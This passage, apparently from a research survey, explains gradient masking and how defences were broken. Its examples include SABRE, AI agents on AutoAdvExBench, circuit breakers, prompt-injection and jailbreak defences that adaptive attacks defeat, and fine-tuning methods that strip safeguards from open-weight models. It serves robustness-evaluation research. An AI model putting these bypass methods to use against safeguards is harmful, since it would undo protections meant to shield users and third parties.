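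SABRE filters each image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. The published results already contained warning signs. On one dataset of spoken commands, accuracy was higher under 20-step PGD (95.68%) than without an attack (83.57%). The paper also reported about 92.66% accuracy at ε = 0.5, a budget that lets an attacker turn every image into the same plain grey.

Carlini broke four successive versions of the code, each with a tiny change:

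1. The original filter was differentiable, but the evaluation had wrapped it in BPDA, which replaced its useful gradient with a worse one. Removing the wrapper and running PGD for longer reduced accuracy to 0% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, removing the wrapper also gave 0%.
2. The designers added a rounding step, which they had written so that it would have a gradient. Applying BPDA to this step brought CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0% on a network that Carlini trained with their code.
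3. A further version rounded pixel values to a few fixed levels inside the filter. PGD received a gradient of zero and left about 90% accuracy. Skipping the rounding during the attack, then restoring it for the test, gave 0%.
4. The last version removed the rounding. PGD now raised accuracy to 100%, so Carlini put a minus sign before the step size. The attack then followed the gradient backwards and left 4% accuracy.

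In the second version, the rounding function returns a constant minus e · x between jumps, where x is the pixel value and e is a small positive number. Its slope there is −e, so an attacker who follows the gradient moves each pixel in the wrong direction. Carlini called this the most extreme gradient masking he had seen. He suggested that retraining or a change in the filter might explain why the fourth version's gradients also pointed backwards, but he did not establish the cause.

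SABRE's designers had run AutoAttack and described their defence as robust to adaptive attacks. They told Carlini they had taken "adaptive" to mean choosing the best attack for each image from a fixed set, and that gradient-free attacks lay outside their threat model. Carlini objected that an attacker who can compute gradients can also choose not to use them. The designers accepted that adversarial examples must exist at ε = 0.5 but said that no attack was guaranteed to find them. That reply describes gradient masking and gives no reason to think the network is robust.

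### AI agents as attackers

Carlini gave GPT-4 the published guidelines and told it where to look, and it identified SABRE's two impossible results. Designing a working attack is much harder. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents, language models that can write and run code, could design one without help.

The researchers narrowed 612,495 papers to 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code no longer ran, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 simplified ones from a course on evaluating robustness. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within a fixed ℓ∞ budget. The researchers count a defence as broken if its accuracy on the altered images falls below half its accuracy on the originals.

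They divided the work into four steps. The table shows how many of the 51 research implementations reached each step with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did best on them in the first version of the study.

| Step | Implementations |
|---|---|
| Run the defence correctly on an image | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient through the whole defence | 22 |
| Use FGSM successfully | 13 |
| Use PGD successfully | 11 |

Old and complicated code caused many of the early failures. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of the TensorFlow library. Masked gradients caused many of the later failures. In one case the agent replaced a non-differentiable operation with an invented gradient that added up the pixels, which gave FGSM no useful direction. When PGD failed because of obfuscated gradients, the agent never found a remedy, although BPDA and averaging had been public since 2018. Giving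 the model the paper that described a successful attack on a defence did not help much.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the simplified implementations but only 13% of the research implementations. In the version of *AutoAdvExBench* published at ICML, Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the simplified implementations and 30% of the research ones, and a combination of several agents reached 87% and 37%. These are the benchmark's latest published results, from mid-2025, so they are a poor guide to what newer agents can do.

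## 2024–2026: Masked gradients in language-model defences

Language-model defences try to stop a model from producing harmful text or obeying instructions that an outsider planted in its input. Since 2024, researchers have re-evaluated many of these defences and found that new attacks often succeed where earlier ones almost always failed. The same thing happened with image defences, but masking is harder to identify in language models because gradient attacks on text are unreliable even when a model has no defence. The closest parallel to masking is in models trained to resist harmful fine-tuning, where the relevant gradient is the parameter gradient.

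### Why gradients are weaker guides for text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. It converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and computes its output from those. An attacker can differentiate the output with respect to an embedding, but can't move the embedding a little way along the gradient, because the result would almost never match a real token. The gradient can only rank possible replacements. If s is the log-probability of the reply the attacker wants, e is the embedding of the current token and e′ is that of a replacement, then

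s(e′) − s(e) ≈ (e′ − e) · ∂s/∂e

This is a straight-line approximation, like the one FGSM uses, but the replacement token may be far from the original. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, the current token is at (0, 0), and moving to (u₁, u₂) changes s by 2u₁ − 2u₁² + 0.5u₂. The gradient at the current token is (2, 0.5).

| Replacement | Embedding | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
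| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| B | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The predicted order is the reverse of the true one, although the function is smooth and the gradient is correct. An attacker who could change the embedding freely would do better, because small steps along the gradient lead to about (0.5, 0.5), where the gain is 0.75.

Because the ranking is so rough, attacks have to test many candidates. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for GCG, a gradient attack on text, that amount to 256,000 queries to choose 20 tokens. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of search as close to random. It adds that the attacker's real aim, a harmful reply, can't be written as a formula, so attacks maximise a substitute, such as the probability that the reply begins by agreeing. An attack can therefore fail because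 it searches poorly over tokens or because its substitute objective is a poor one, even if the defence hasn't affected the gradient.

Masking is whatever the defence adds to these difficulties. To look for it, researchers can run the same attack on a model with and without the defence. They can also attack the embeddings directly, since the discreteness of text can't explain a failure there.

### Circuit breakers

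Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, proposed a defence that acts on a model's representations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Training compares the model with a frozen copy of the original and minimises

c₁ · ReLU( cos( r(x), r₀(x) ) ) + c₂ · ‖ r(x′) − r₀(x′) ‖

Here r and r₀ are the new and original representations, x is harmful text and x′ is harmless text. The first term makes the representations of harmful text perpendicular to the original ones, so that the model can't continue such text coherently. The second term preserves the model's ordinary behaviour. The weights c₁ and c₂ change during training, with more emphasis on the first term at the start.

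The table gives the attack success rates, in percent, that Zou and colleagues reported. The only defence in "ordinary" models is training to refuse harmful requests. PAIR uses a language model to search for prompts and needs no gradients. The last row is the average over nine attacks and one test without an attack.

| Attack | Mistral-7B, ordinary | Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B, ordinary | Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers |
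|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Embedding attack | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Average | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

GCG beats PAIR on both ordinary models but loses to it on both defended ones. Masking would produce this reversal. The general difficulty of attacking text doesn't explain it, because GCG faces that difficulty on the ordinary models too. But GCG tends to produce gibberish, and the defence may handle gibberish better than fluent prompts. Training with circuit breakers doesn't involve an attack, so masking couldn't have lowered the training loss by weakening the attack. Masking could still have arisen as a side effect, as it did in the networks trained for privacy.

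Zou and colleagues also tested R2D2, a model adversarially trained against GCG. GCG succeeded against it only 7.8% of the time, compared with 59.9% for PAIR and 46.3% for the embedding attack. One-step training on images produced similar results. The success rates could mean either that R2D2 learned to resist only the kind of text that GCG produces, or that its gradient misleads GCG.

A month after the circuit-breaker paper appeared, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) questioned its embedding results in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. The attack used there could change the embeddings without limit, and work on images had shown that an unlimited attack should always succeed. Schwinn and Geisler acknowledged that this might not carry over directly to language models. The table shows the attack's success rate, in percent, after they changed its settings.

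| Embedding attack | Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| New optimiser and starting point | 57.2 | 51.7 |
| The same, with several replies per request | 100 | 100 |

Schwinn and Geisler's results leave the cause of the original failure open, and they don't call it gradient masking. The original attack took steps in proportion to the gradient's size and was very sensitive to the step size, while the new one uses only the gradient's sign. A very small gradient could explain the improvement, as it did in Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's experiment with two parallel lines. But Schwinn and Geisler also changed the starting point and reported no gradient measurements. The final rise to 100% came from judging more replies for each request, which increases the attacker's chances regardless of the gradient.

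If the gradient was masked, the masking was weak, since another gradient attack succeeded despite it. The new attack also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers, so its 100% success rate doesn't show whether the defence made attacks any harder. Schwinn and Geisler consider embedding attacks unrealistic for models that users can reach only through a text interface, but useful for checking claims of very high robustness.

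### Twelve defences under stronger attacks

Nasr and colleagues tested circuit breakers again in 2025, together with eleven other defences. Some target jailbreaks, in which users try to get around a model's safeguards. Others target prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the model will read. The table compares attack success rates, in percent, from weaker evaluations with those from attacks the researchers adapted to each defence. A dash means their main discussion gives no specific earlier figure.

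| Defence | Approach | Weaker evaluation | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | As low as 1 | Over 95 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | As low as 1 | Over 95 |
| RPO | Adds an optimised prompt | – | 98 |
| Circuit breakers | Changes representations of harmful text | 3.8 and 9.8 on average | 100 |
| StruQ | Trains on prompt injections | – | 100 |
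| MetaSecAlign | Trains on prompt injections | 2 | 96 |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect suspicious text | – | Over 90 |
| PIGuard | Detects suspicious text | – | 71 |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a hidden task | Near 0 | Over 80 |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a different request | – | 76, or 95 if the attacker knows the design |

The figures come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. For Data Sentinel, the earlier figure is the share of attacks the detector missed, and the later one is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task.

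These results don't show masking in any of the twelve defences. Many of the weaker evaluations used fixed lists of known attack texts, which don't use the defended model's gradient, so masking can't explain why those attacks failed. Most of the successful attacks used reinforcement learning or a search over texts and didn't need that gradient either. Nasr and colleagues attacked RPO with a gradient attack and, separately, with reinforcement learning. The gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%, which gives no sign of masking.

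Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and recommend other methods. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people broke every scenario the researchers examined. On a selected subset, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants together succeeded 100% of the time. On images, PGD finds adversarial examples far better than people do. If a gradient-free attack beats a gradient attack on an image classifier, that is therefore a useful warning sign of gradient masking. On a language model, the same result may reflect only the usual difficulty of using gradients on tokens, but it is stronger evidence of masking if it appears only after the defence is added.

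### Training models to resist fine-tuning

Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it, or train it further, on data of their choice. A little fine-tuning is often enough to remove a model's safeguards. Tamper-resistant training tries to prevent this. Here the attacker changes the model's weights instead of its input, and so follows the gradient with respect to the weights.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed a method called TAR. It first suppresses the model's knowledge of a hazardous subject, then trains the model against simulated attackers who try to restore it:

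min over θ of λ₁ · E[ L_TR( attack(θ) ) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned it for 64 steps, and L_TR is low if the model still lacks the knowledge. L_retain preserves the model's other abilities. This is adversarial training with an attack on the weights instead of the image. Differentiating through all 64 steps may not be feasible, so the trainer treats the attacker's change to the weights as fixed. BPDA with the identity function makes a similar approximation when it skips a defence's processing step.

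Tamirisa and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The table shows accuracy in percent, and random guessing would score 25%. The last column shows the average accuracy across 26 fine-tuning attacks for biosecurity and 24 for the other subjects.

| Subject | No defence | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
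| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

With the best earlier method, accuracy on biosecurity rose from 29.9% to 61.3% after the same attacks. TAR lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by 10.6 points on average, and Tamirisa and colleagues reported that it was less reliable against some kinds of fine-tuning and some learning rates.

They also described an early failure that resembles learned masking. Training the model to maximise the simulated attacker's loss disrupted only the start of the attack, because the loss became very large for the first few fine-tuning steps but was low in later ones. They switched to a loss that makes the model's predictions as uncertain as possible, and the disruption then lasted for the whole simulated attack.

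### How durability depended on the evaluation

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that rerunning the same attacks, or changing their settings slightly, was enough to overcome TAR. They first repeated three of the original biosecurity attacks with five random seeds each. Tamirisa's team had reported that two failed completely and the third restored accuracy to about 45%. Those results fell within the range of the new runs, but the best run of each attack restored it to over 60%. Using other training software and slightly different settings made the attacks more consistent.

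Qi and colleagues also objected to reporting an average over many attacks, most of which were variants of the same procedure. A real attacker can try several attacks and keep the best, as AutoAttack does on images.

In the failed attacks, the loss rose sharply during the first few steps because the parameter gradients were extremely large. Qi and colleagues suspected that the large gradients caused oversized updates that damaged the model. With settings that made the start of fine-tuning more stable, the loss fell smoothly and the attack always recovered most of the accuracy. They concluded that TAR may depend on this initial instability.

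Such a defence can work without removing any knowledge. Fine-tuning on data with none of the suppressed material also restored much of the accuracy, and an early version of the model scored above 45% when the researchers changed only how they asked the questions. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, likewise raised attack success on safeguarded open-weight models from below 10% to between 16% and 96% without fine-tuning them.

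### How far the parallel with masking holds

The parameter gradient can mislead an attacker even in a model with one weight, w. Suppose the attacker minimises the loss w²/2 by plain gradient descent, starting from w = 1 with a step size of 0.1. The defender can store a number u = 1/c and compute the weight as w = c · u, which gives the same output before the attack for any nonzero c. But the gradient with respect to u is c times the gradient with respect to w, and any change in u changes w by c times as much, so w moves c² times as far in one step.

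| c | w after one step | w after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 10 | −9 | 81 |

With c = 0.1 the attack barely moves, and with c = 10 it diverges. Dividing the step size by c² makes all three attacks identical. An attacker could undo the rescaling in defensive distillation in much the same way.

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) give a general argument that measuring how much information about the harmful data or labels remains can't guarantee slow recovery of a capability. Rewriting a model's parameters can change how fast gradient descent restores the capability without changing the model's function. They construct a case in which both of the measures they study are zero, yet one gradient step restores the capability.

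The comparison with input-gradient masking has limits. An image attacker cannot change the network's weights, whereas a fine-tuning attacker changes the weights that make the gradient misleading, so the obstacle may disappear as training continues. Hiding an adversarial example also does not remove it, but a tamper-resistant model is meant to make recovery difficult, so a gradient that slows every practical attack would count as a success. Qi and colleagues compare this to a safe certified to withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. The instability they found in TAR falls short of that standard because an attacker could avoid it by changing a few settings.

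An attacker can also train for longer. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) treats the amount of fine-tuning like a perturbation budget, except that the attacker chooses it after the model is released. It tests defences by continuing the same attack for three passes through the data, and reports that their protection erodes. *TamperTest* measures safety and ability throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after, which would reveal a defence that disrupts only the first few steps.

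*TamperBench* (2026) re-implements seven methods, including Booster, a defence that penalises the progress a single step of harmful fine-tuning would make. As in one-step adversarial training, a model could satisfy this penalty by making the first step useless while later steps still work. In one *TamperBench* test, Booster reduced a harmfulness score after fine-tuning from 0.18 to 0.03, so it can give some protection against an actual attack.

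### Disagreement over measuring robustness

Rando and colleagues argue that robustness is harder to define, achieve and measure for language models than for image classifiers. In an image evaluation, the attack succeeds if the classifier gives a wrong label, and the attacker has a clear limit, such as 8/255 per pixel. A jailbreak may use any text, and often another language model has to judge whether the reply is harmful. For models meant to resist fine-tuning, the tester has to check a gradient that often has a thousand times as many dimensions as an input gradient, and choose among many more attack settings.

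Rando and colleagues also discuss several opposing views. One is that the field has made progress by moving from artificial problems to real ones, so its problems only seem to have become harder. Another is that preventing jailbreaks should be simpler than classifying images correctly, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. They reply that the same harmful information can appear in many forms, or be spread across answers to several innocent-looking questions. They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but see little improvement against the strongest attacks.

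Nasr and colleagues succeeded against all twelve defences, which shows that testers can expose weak language-model defences even without a reliable gradient attack. Their result doesn't make it easier to tell why an earlier attack failed, and few studies appear to separate masking from the other causes. Rando and colleagues recommend working on narrower problems with precise rules, and mention jailbreaks limited to a fixed-length prefix as a possible example. Such a limit would again give testers a budget that they could double or remove to check whether the attack improves.
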